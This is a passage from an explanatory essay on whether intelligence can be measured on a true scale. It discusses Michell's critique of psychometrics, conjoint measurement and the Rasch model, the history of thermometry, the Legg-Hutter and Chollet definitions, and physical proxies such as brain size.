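Looking for the right scale of intelligence makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts, as length and mass do. Military rank doesn't, because a colonel outranks a captain but not by any particular amount. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since 1990 that psychologists do not know whether intelligence is like length or like rank. If it is like rank, there is no true scale with equal units to discover, and a modeller choosing between A and log A in a growth equation has no correct choice.

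### Michell's objection

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. Measuring an attribute means finding the ratio of one amount of it to another, as when someone finds that a hallway is four metres long. Only attributes with a certain internal structure, called quantities, have amounts that stand in ratios.
2. An attribute can have an order without having this structure. The claim that an attribute is a quantity is therefore a hypothesis about the world, and it could be false.
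3. Psychologists rely on this hypothesis. When Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that performance on a mental task combines a general ability with an ability specific to the task, he treated both abilities as quantities.
4. Psychologists have never seriously tested the hypothesis.
5. They therefore do not know whether their tests measure anything.

Michell concludes only that nobody has grounds to say intelligence is a quantity, not that it isn't one. He calls the field pathological because he thinks it also hides this lack of grounds. If measurement is any assignment of numerals by rule, as Stevens held, a psychologist can measure intelligence without reaching step 2. For *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell looked up the definition of measurement in 44 books from a university's psychology library. Thirty-nine gave some version of Stevens's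 formula, and none came close to the definition used in physics. Michell blames psychologists' wish for scientific prestige and research money, but the five steps do not depend on that explanation.

The German mathematician Otto Hölder published the conditions for being a quantity in 1901. For an attribute to have a simple order, its levels only have to form a consistent ranking without ties. For it to be a quantity, the difference between two amounts must also be an amount of the same attribute. Length meets this condition, since the difference between a five-metre rod and a three-metre rod is a length of two metres, but military rank does not, since the difference between a colonel and a captain is not a rank. Amounts must also add up to the same total in whatever order they are combined, and if the quantity is continuous, there must be no gaps between them.

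Order alone does not make an attribute a quantity, because Hölder's conditions require more than order. Some psychologists have assumed that order is sufficient. In *Thorndike's Credo*, Michell traces this assumption to Edward Thorndike's 1918 maxim that everything that exists does so in some amount, which implies that every ordered attribute is a quantity.

Anyone can check some of the conditions for length to be a quantity by laying rods end to end. Nobody can do the same with intelligence. Two people who each solve half the problems on a test may still solve only half of them when they work together. But failing this check does not rule out intelligence being a quantity, because temperature fails it too. Pouring water at 20 °C into water at 40 °C does not produce water at 60 °C. Michell points out that all the evidence that temperature and density are quantities is indirect, so psychologists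 would need indirect evidence too.

### Measuring by trade-offs

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that such evidence can come from rankings alone. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two attributes together produce a third. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give the example of momentum, which depends on mass and velocity. Suppose an experimenter can tell only which of two balls has more momentum, by making them collide head-on and stick together, then seeing which way they roll. If a light, fast ball exactly stops a heavy, slow one, the experimenter learns how much extra speed makes up for how much missing mass. With enough of these trade-offs, the experimenter can work out scales for both mass and velocity.

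The same reasoning applies to people and tasks, and it lets us compare gaps in ability without laying anything end to end. Suppose Ben does exactly as well on hard puzzles as Ann does on medium ones, so his advantage over her makes up for the extra difficulty. If Cara does exactly as well on hard puzzles as Ben does on medium ones, her advantage over Ben makes up for the same extra difficulty. The gap in ability between Ann and Ben therefore equals the gap between Ben and Cara.

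This works only if the trade-offs are consistent with one another. The best-known check is the double cancellation condition. For these three people and three kinds of puzzle, it says:

If Ann does better on medium puzzles than Ben does on hard ones, and Ben does better on easy puzzles than Cara does on medium ones, then Ann must do better on easy puzzles than Cara does on hard ones.

To see why, suppose performance depends only on ability minus difficulty. The first comparison then shows that the step from medium to hard is bigger than the gap between Ann and Ben. The second shows the step from easy to medium is bigger than the gap between Ben and Cara. Together, the two steps must be bigger than the two gaps, so Ann on easy puzzles must beat Cara on hard ones.

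This table of success rates passes:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| Ben | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Cara | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Ann's 38% on medium puzzles beats Ben's 27% on hard ones, and Ben's 88% on easy puzzles beats Cara's 82% on medium ones. As the condition requires, Ann's 73% on easy puzzles also beats Cara's 50% on hard ones. The next table differs only in Cara's result on hard puzzles, and it fails:

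| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| Ben | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Cara | 78% | 82% | 95% |

The first two comparisons have the same results as before, but Ann's 73% is now below Cara's 78%. No choice of numbers for the three abilities and three difficulties can reproduce this pattern by subtraction, however we stretch the scale of success rates. Cara may have learned a trick that helps only with hard puzzles.

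Both tables rank the people and the puzzles in the same order, so a researcher who looked only at rankings would miss the difference between the tables. The informative comparisons are between a more able person on a harder task and a less able person on an easier one, because who will do better cannot be predicted from the rankings. Michell calculates that these comparisons account for half of what is required for an attribute to be a quantity, and order accounts for the other half.

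Passing the double cancellation test does not prove that ability is a quantity. Some tables pass without being additive, and larger tables must meet an endless hierarchy of further conditions of the same type. But even a table with five people and five tasks contains 100 combinations of three people and three tasks, which gives many chances to detect a false hypothesis.

### The Rasch model

Real success rates contain chance variation, which Luce and Tukey's theory does not allow for. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that does. It gives the probability P that a person with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b:

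P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here e is about 2.72. If ability equals difficulty, the person succeeds half the time. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72 for any person and any task. The passing table above comes from this equation, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Ann, Ben and Cara and difficulties of 2, 0.5 and −1. On medium puzzles their odds are 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48.

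Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argued that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of Luce and Tukey's theory, since the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is ability minus difficulty. A test-maker can add the same number to every ability and difficulty without changing any prediction, and can also change the size of the unit by putting a scaling constant into the equation. An interval scale permits these same changes, which is the main reason people say that the Rasch model produces an interval scale.

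But the predictions also stay the same if we set A = e^θ and B = e^b, which turns the equation into P = A/(A + B). Ann, Ben and Cara now have abilities of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the gap between Ben and Cara is 2.72 times the gap between Ann and Ben, though the two gaps were equal on the first scale. Because the first scale is the logarithm of the second, a modeller could not tell whether an AI system's growth is linear or exponential even if the Rasch model fit perfectly.

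Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, makes the more general point that any order-preserving change to θ fits the data just as well if the modeller makes an offsetting change to the rest of the equation. Ballou found that some psychometricians regard θ as an interval scale, others regard it as an ordinal one, some consider the choice of scale arbitrary, and some are unsure.

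### Can a model with chance in it measure anything?

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, agree that Michell's objection applies to classical test theory, the older approach in which a person's score is a true score plus error. The true score is defined as the average over endless independent repetitions of the test, which nobody can carry out, so no data could contradict the theory. They deny that the objection applies to item response models, which give the chance of success on a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. The Rasch model is the simplest of these. Researchers regularly reject such models when their predictions fail.

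When a model fails, the mistake may be in the assumption that ability is a quantity, the assumption that only one ability affects the answers, or the exact shape of the equation. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists always test several hypotheses together. They add that ability could be a quantity and still break the cancellation conditions. For example, a badly written puzzle might tempt very intelligent people into over-complicated answers, making it harder than another puzzle for them but easier for everyone else.

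Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, argued that researchers could test the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative on its own if they accepted the model's other assumptions as settled. The textbooks he examined never mention that a model might fit badly because the attribute is not quantitative. Test-makers also tend to drop questions that fit badly, which makes a good fit weaker evidence that the attribute is a quantity. A model can also fit when levels of the attribute can only be ranked. Michell cites questions based on Piaget's stages of child development, where the answers fit the Rasch model even though the theory contains no quantities.

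He also argues that the Rasch model's equal intervals come from error. If only ability and difficulty affected performance, people would always solve tasks below their level and never solve tasks above it. Their results would rank them but show nothing about the distances between them. In the model, all the information about distances comes from occasional slips and lucky successes, together with an assumption about how these are distributed. Removing error would therefore leave a researcher with only a ranking, whereas in other sciences it makes measurement more precise.

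This argument seems too strong if it means that chance variation is never informative. A chess player who wins 55% of games against an opponent is presumably closer in strength to that opponent than one who wins 95%. But the argument shows that the unit depends on how erratic the test-takers are. If everyone became half as erratic, with no change in ability or difficulty, Ben's success rate on medium puzzles would rise from 62% to 73% and the model would put him twice as far above them. This worry is mostly theoretical for people, but developers can choose how random a language model's answers are. If they remove the randomness, the language model solves a given task either every time or never, and repeating the task gives no information about how far the model's ability is above or below the task's difficulty.

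In 2008, the psychologist Andrew Kyngdon objected to calling the Rasch model a form of conjoint measurement. Conjoint measurement starts with relations that people can observe, such as which of two performances is better, and establishes whether numbers can represent them. The Rasch model starts with probabilities, which are already numbers and which nobody observes. Borsboom and Mellenbergh largely concede the difference, but say that a modeller has to assume an unobserved ability exists and then test what follows, as science usually does with unobserved things. That is a good defence of the method, but it makes the equal intervals one of the modeller's assumptions.

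### Testing for equal intervals

Few researchers have checked the cancellation conditions on real data. Perline and colleagues checked them on results from an intelligence test given to Danish soldiers and from nine yes-or-no items that the United States parole board used to predict which prisoners would complete parole. The parole data violated the conditions often, but the intelligence data did not.

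In the parole data, even the order of difficulty of the items changed from group to group. Among prisoners who met three of the nine criteria, 67% had no history of opiate or barbiturate use, and 52% had been at least 18 when first committed. Among those who met six, the figures were 78% and 97%. The drug criterion was easier to meet than the age criterion for the first group but harder for the second, so no single scale of difficulty can represent both groups.

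In 1993 Lazar Stankov and Adam Cregan tested the conditions on letter-series puzzles, a common type of intelligence question, varying how much the puzzles taxed memory and how motivated people were. The results supported the conditions, but the tables were only three by three, which made the conditions easy to meet. In some studies of attitudes that used six statements, a random ordering would have passed double cancellation about 59% of the time. When Kyngdon and Ben Richards used eight statements in 2007, double cancellation failed.

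Sampling error makes these results harder to interpret, since a few unlucky answers can reverse a comparison. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) improved a statistical method for estimating success rates subject to the order conditions of conjoint measurement. Domingue checked the method on simulated data, then applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. In 2011, Kyngdon ran a related test on reading questions whose difficulty came from a framework for grading texts. The answers met the conditions only after he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the framework's difficulties. The framework's intervals therefore lack support, though another set of difficulties might fit the answers better.

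*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* reports simulations in which the checks often missed violations of the axioms with 250 test-takers but worked consistently with 1,000. This weakens the excuse that nobody can test whether intelligence is a quantity.

AI systems are in one respect better subjects for these tests than people. A researcher can't get a thousand fresh attempts at the same puzzle from one person, so Perline and colleagues had to pool people with the same total score and treat them as equally able. A language model can start from the same state on every attempt, so researchers can estimate its success rate on a single task directly. They have mostly not used this advantage so far, and Perrier observes that people who evaluate AI rarely use modern measurement theory.

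### When the scale changes the conclusion

Unequal intervals do not always cause trouble. In a dissertation, Domingue (2012) applied the Rasch model to data that did not follow it. This squeezed the estimates together at the lower end of the ability range, but the distortions were small in simulated comparisons of schools and teaching programmes.

Equal intervals matter more when researchers compare people at different levels. Suppose one teacher's pupils improve from 15 to 20 on average and another's from 25 to 30. The gains are equal if the scale has equal intervals. Squaring the scores makes the second teacher's gain larger (275 against 175), while taking their square roots makes the first teacher's gain larger (0.60 against 0.48). Ballou found that real estimates based on pupils' gains, which some school systems use to judge teachers, changed when the calculation used only the order of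 the scores.

Test publishers face the same problem when they place pupils of different ages on a single scale, which is called vertical scaling. One use of such a scale is to see whether pupils' abilities spread out as they get older. For the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills, a widely used American series, the answer depended on the method. An older method devised by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which assumes that ability follows a normal curve in each school year, showed the spread growing from one year to the next, so weaker pupils appeared to be falling further behind. After the publisher switched to an item response model in the early 1980s, the results showed the spread shrinking from one year to the next, so weaker pupils appeared to be catching up.

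The psychometrician Wendy Yen, whom Ballou quotes, doubted that there was a correct answer. A child may learn the names of letters one day, their sounds another, and the meanings of groups of letters on a third. Yen saw no way to establish that such different achievements are a certain number of units apart on one trait.

In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that a finding about test scores can depend on how the scale spaces them. Earlier studies had found that the gap in reading scores between black and white American children widened in the first years of school, which suggested that schools might be part of the cause. The economists transformed the scores from two large surveys in ways that kept every child's rank but changed the spacing between scores. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond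 and Lang concluded that the growth from the start of kindergarten to the end of first grade probably reflected the choice of scale.

### The comparison with temperature

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how thermometer makers solved the same problem. People could tell hotter from colder by touch, but not reliably, since lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. In the early seventeenth century, experimenters built thermoscopes, tubes with no numerical scale in which a liquid moved as the temperature changed. They trusted thermoscopes at first because the instruments mostly agreed with touch, and later trusted them over touch when the two disagreed.

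Assigning numbers to temperature required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Experimenters who used boiling water had to learn to control the air pressure and even the choice of vessel, because both affect the temperature at which water boils. The larger difficulty was deciding how to space the degrees between the fixed points. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol one reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. Both can show which of two things is hotter, but they give different values for how much hotter it is.

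In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and found that mercury thermometers came closest to the temperatures he calculated. Critics replied that his calculation assumed every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. In the 1840s Victor Regnault avoided the assumption by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test, while air thermometers did well.

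William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule estimated from experiments that air thermometers departed only slightly from the new scale. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, researchers used an imperfect standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first.

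Intelligence research shares some features with eighteenth-century thermometry. People can often rank one another roughly, and test results mostly match those rankings and sometimes give reason to revise them. Different scoring methods give the same order but different spacing, much as mercury and alcohol thermometers did. The cancellation conditions provide something like Regnault's test, a consistency check that does not require knowing the true intervals in advance.

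Intelligence has no good fixed points on which to base a scale. Test-makers reset the performance that counts as an IQ of 100 whenever they draw a new sample of people. A puzzle stays the same, but it becomes easier for a person who has practised similar puzzles or for an AI system whose training data included the solution.

Intelligence research also lacks a theory like Thomson's. His scale came from laws that connected temperature with heat and work, which physicists could measure in other ways. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one task is harder than another, but Michell notes that none explains what would make a task require exactly twice as much ability. Until one does, researchers have little basis for correcting either scale when two scales differ in spacing.

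Temperature is also an example chosen because its measurement succeeded. Mineral hardness began as a ranking too. Engineers now have several numerical scales for hardness, based on how a material resists scratching, how deeply a weight dents it and how high a hammer bounces off it. These scales are useful, but they measure different properties, and no theory has combined them into a single quantity. Intelligence could likewise turn out to be several properties that need separate scales.

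## Definitions that make intelligence a number

Psychologists start from test scores and ask whether they reflect an underlying quantity. Some computer scientists instead start by defining intelligence as a mathematical quantity, so that every person, animal and program has an amount of it. This avoids Michell's question, but raises the questions of whether anyone can find that amount and whether it has much to do with what people mean by intelligence.

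### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses each part of it mathematically. An agent can be anything that acts, such as a person or a program. Each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

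The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition also needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs.

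The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an IQ test. Agents that favor simple patterns do well under Υ because simple environments carry most of the weight.

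Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns reward by pressing the left of two buttons, in the second by alternating between them, and the third is chess. (A real description of chess would take far more than 6 bits.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of a general learner | Reward of a chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
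| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1 |

The learner's universal intelligence is 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.277. The chess program's is 1/64, or about 0.016. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. Their reason is that the basic program can learn a little in almost any environment.

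### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate Υ, because the sum has infinitely many terms and provably no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and no set of tests can check for every pattern. If statisticians defined randomness as passing their existing tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all, so they keep the strong definition and try to improve the tests. This reply is good as long as the definition settles what the tests should approximate, but the definition of Υ doesn't, because it leaves the reference machine unspecified.

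Any reference machine can run another's programs with a translator. If the translator is 20 bits long, switching machines adds at most 20 bits to the complexity of any environment. That is negligible when K is in the millions, but it can still change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Suppose the example above used a different machine with chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 4 and 5. The learner would then score 0.119 and the chess program 0.5, reversing their order even though neither agent has changed.

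Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it outweighs almost everything else. On that machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. A similar construction can make AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine, score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure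 is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but excluding them would require a rule that identifies the natural ones, and nobody has found one. Markus Müller tried in 2010, using the length of the programs that machines need to simulate one another, but the attempt failed for mathematical reasons. Requiring a short translator does not help much either, because someone still has to choose the machine to translate from, and a rigged machine may need only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

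Another objection is that Υ rewards success in environments nobody cares about. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, just as a fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes but could not survive on Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route between points on a map, but do worse than a very simple algorithm when asked for the longest. Chollet thinks the choice of which tasks matter is subjective, so AI researchers should measure intelligence against human tasks. Legg and Hutter regard independence from human concerns as an advantage, and accept that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

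*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple environments more weight. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the weighting already assumes success in different environments can be compared and added up.

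One response is to restrict the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, mentions this option but warns that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. Someone would also have to choose the tasks. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) suggests using a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that common real-world challenges have short programs. Either change would make the score more relevant to people, but the measure would then depend on somebody's judgement of what matters, which its designers had hoped to avoid.

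### What kind of scale it is

Once someone has fixed the reference machine, Υ does more than rank agents. It is an amount of expected reward, so the step from 0.2 to 0.3 is as large as the step from 0.3 to 0.4. But equal amounts of reward may not be equal amounts of intelligence. The score of the learner in the first table would rise by 0.025 if it improved from 0.6 to 0.8 at alternating buttons, but by only 0.014 if it went from 0.1 to perfect play at chess. Few people would say that it gained more intelligence from the buttons than from chess. On one of Leike and Hutter's machines, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

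Ratios of scores are also unreliable, because they depend on where zero is set. A score of zero would mean earning no reward in any environment, which is impossible because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Random behaviour could instead serve as the zero point. With a suitably symmetrical choice of weights, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. If two other agents score 0.6 and 0.7, the second is about 17% better measured from zero reward but twice as good measured from random behaviour. Scores also cannot exceed 1, so no agent can have a thousand times the universal intelligence of a person who scores more than 0.001.

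Υ is therefore an interval scale of expected reward for anyone who accepts a particular reference machine, but people who prefer different machines may not even get the same ranking of agents.

### Running the tests

Legg and Veness built a practical version called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Their software generates random programs in a language with only a few commands and uses each program as an environment. It generates short programs more often than long ones, which gives simpler environments more weight without calculating the complexity of any of them. The software discards programs that run for too long. It also runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour scores zero on average.

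They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were random choice, a program that only tracks which action yields the most reward, three variants of a simple learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly at first, while the other agents kept their order. Even this ranking therefore depends on how much time the agents have. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference.

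This is some evidence that an ordinary reference machine can give sensible results, though Legg and Veness call it a single data point. The test covered six programs and no people, and the programs were easy to rank in advance, so the results confirmed what the test's designers already believed.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave the same seven exercises to 20 PhD students and university staff and to a Q-learning program. Each exercise took place on a network of three to nine cells. Two other agents, called Good and Evil, moved around the network in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards. The test-taker had between 20 and 80 moves to work out which agent was which and collect as much reward as possible. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with nothing to suggest which agent was Evil. The program received the same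 information as data. Average rewards could range from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0.

| | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.44 |

The difference in means was not statistically significant. Both did worse when Good and Evil moved in more complex patterns, as the theory predicts.

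Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and university researchers. They admitted several simplifications, most of which favoured Q-learning. They had also tried 400 combinations of settings for it and used the best. But they mainly blamed the weighting, which makes simple environments so common that there is little room for rich interaction. They wanted environments that reward social abilities and building on earlier knowledge.

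Legg and Veness offer a different explanation. They think the experiment departed far from universal intelligence, because its environments did not come from a general-purpose reference machine and had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Both explanations may be right. In either case, the experimenters trusted their own judgement of who was more intelligent over the formally derived test, much as the first users of thermoscopes trusted their sense of touch. That was reasonable, but it means the score's authority did not come from the mathematics alone.

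### Chollet's alternative

Υ depends only on how much reward an agent collects, so an agent that looked up every move in a vast table of stored answers could score almost as high as AIXI. Legg and Hutter accept this because such a machine would still solve a huge range of problems.

Chollet does mind. He argues that developers can "buy" skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, and that skill acquired this way is no evidence that the system can handle anything new. His definition of intelligence as efficient learning follows from this, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts its formula in words as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it requires. For a single task, and leaving out the averaging over tasks and training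 histories, the core of the formula is

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not give away. Prior knowledge is the share already in the system at the start, and experience is the share it receives during training. Suppose system A wins 95% of its games after practising on almost every position it will meet, and system B wins 85% after a few dozen games. If both have passed the level of skill that the tester asks for, the calculation might look like this:

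| | Win rate | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| System B | 85% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

A is the better player, but B is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody knows how to measure the real ones. All three quantities are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can calculate them exactly. A tester would also have to know how much of the solution a system already contains, which for a language model means estimating how much of its vast training text is relevant to the task.

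In people, it is hard to separate what they know at birth from their ability to learn. Chollet wants to count innate knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects, other agents, small numbers and geometry, as prior knowledge. He excludes innate learning strategies because in his view they are part of intelligence itself. But he concedes that the boundary is subjective, and that the brain's machinery for navigation could be counted as either. Counting it as knowledge increases the denominator, so people score lower than they would if it were counted as a learning strategy. Psychologists have not agreed on what knowledge is innate either.

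Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They say nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is an argument against measuring efficiency in the use of brain tissue or computing power, but Chollet's formula measures efficiency in the use of information. Υ also favours agents that learn quickly, since slow learners miss early rewards. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat the knowledge an agent starts with, which Υ leaves out and Chollet counts against the agent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a middle position, doubting that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepting efficient learning as one sign of it.

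Chollet also designed a set of visual puzzles, the first of the ARC tests, to put his ideas into practice. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, objects that the formula has no practical role in them, since people design most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, which the formula does not convert into an amount of intelligence.

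### Ranking without ordinary units

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, measures intelligence with ordinals instead of ordinary numbers. Mathematicians use ordinals to extend counting beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and much larger ordinals. Computer programs can describe many of these ordinals, and Alexander conjectures that each new advance in describing them takes more intelligence than the last.

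The agents in this theory are highly idealised in that they take no actions and work out everything that follows from what they know. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal for which it knows a valid program. Levels have a definite order but no fixed unit. For example, ω + 1 is larger than ω, but 1 + ω equals ω.

Alexander uses ordinals because ordinary numbers can force a conclusion about intelligence that has nothing to do with intelligence. If each agent in an endless series scores at least one point more than the last on an ordinary number scale, the series must eventually overtake any given agent. Alexander sees no reason why it should, since a master agent could go on forever designing better agents while keeping every one of them below its own level. Ordinals allow this because 1, 2, 3 and all later finite levels remain below ω.

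Alexander also proves that if one agent knows a program that lists everything a second agent knows, and knows that all of it is true, the first agent has the higher level. Alexander treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a machine that knew this about a successor it designed would have a higher level than the successor. The proof does not cover a machine that builds a learning system without knowing whether the system's later beliefs will be true. Alexander accepts that real intelligence probably can't be ranked on a single scale, and defends the measure as a simplification, like IQ.

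### Recent uses

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use Υ to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. They call the measure hypothetical and their use of it "not literal", and they define the points on the continuum by comparison with people. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report gives no Υ score for either, so the distance between them is unspecified. It also notes that AIXI is a learning algorithm, and that a fair comparison would be with the method used to train a language model, or with the finished model if AIXI were given the same training data.

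Other researchers still want a number they can calculate or at least estimate. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity that does not require specifying goals. The paper answers the objection that this merely redefines intelligence by arguing that the measure captures a real physical quantity even if intelligence is not a natural kind. That may be true, but brain weight and reaction time are also real physical quantities, so this does not show that the measure captures intelligence.

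Hernández-Orallo has gone furthest towards a working test, by using a language model as the reference machine. The test-taker sees the start of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and must continue it. The rule here might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty, in bits, is the sum of two terms. The first depends on how improbable the best statement of the rule is under the language model, given the sequence, and the second is the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to carry out the rule. Because a modest model can check a rule that it could not have discovered, the test can include items that no current system can solve. Among twelve language models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

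Hernández-Orallo describes the bits as a ratio scale. They have a zero and a clear meaning, since each extra bit doubles the time that a systematic search for the rule could take. But a model that can solve 40-bit items is twice as able as one that stops at 20 bits if we count bits, and about a million times as able if we count the length of the search. The bits also depend on the language model that sets the difficulty, so choosing a reference machine now means choosing a language model. Most language models are trained on human writing, which probably makes their measures of simplicity more alike, and closer to ours, than those of two arbitrary machines.

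## Brain size, computing power and other physical proxies

Some quantities connected with intelligence can be counted or measured in physical units, such as brain volume, neuron count, reaction time in milliseconds, and the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. These are all ratio scales, which have a true zero, so a training run of 10^25 operations is ten times as large as one of 10^24. This makes them attractive to modellers, who can put them straight into a growth equation and check the figures with an instrument.

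A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres has twice the volume of one of 700, but it would be twice as intelligent only if intelligence were proportional to volume. Researchers usually have only a correlation between a proxy and intelligence, and rarely know the rule that connects them.

### What a correlation permits

Suppose a proxy and a trait both follow normal curves and have a correlation of r. If we pick two people at random, the chance that the one who is higher on the proxy is also higher on the trait is

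1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

We can see why by measuring the differences between the two people in standard deviations. The difference on the trait is r times the difference on the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a random part independent of the proxy. On a graph of the proxy difference against the random part, the points spread equally in all directions from the centre, so the share of points in any wedge depends only on its angle. The pairs in which the same person is higher on both the proxy and the trait fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of 90° plus arcsin(r). Together, the wedges cover half the circle when r is 0 and all of it when r is 1.

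A correlation of r also implies that people 3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy will average 3r standard deviations above the mean on the trait. The table gives the results for IQ.

| r | Chance that the higher of two on the proxy is higher on IQ | Average IQ of people 3 standard deviations up on the proxy | Range that contains 95% of them | Share with an IQ above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
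| 0.24 | 58% | 110.8 | 82–139 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 127.0 | 103–151 | 7% |
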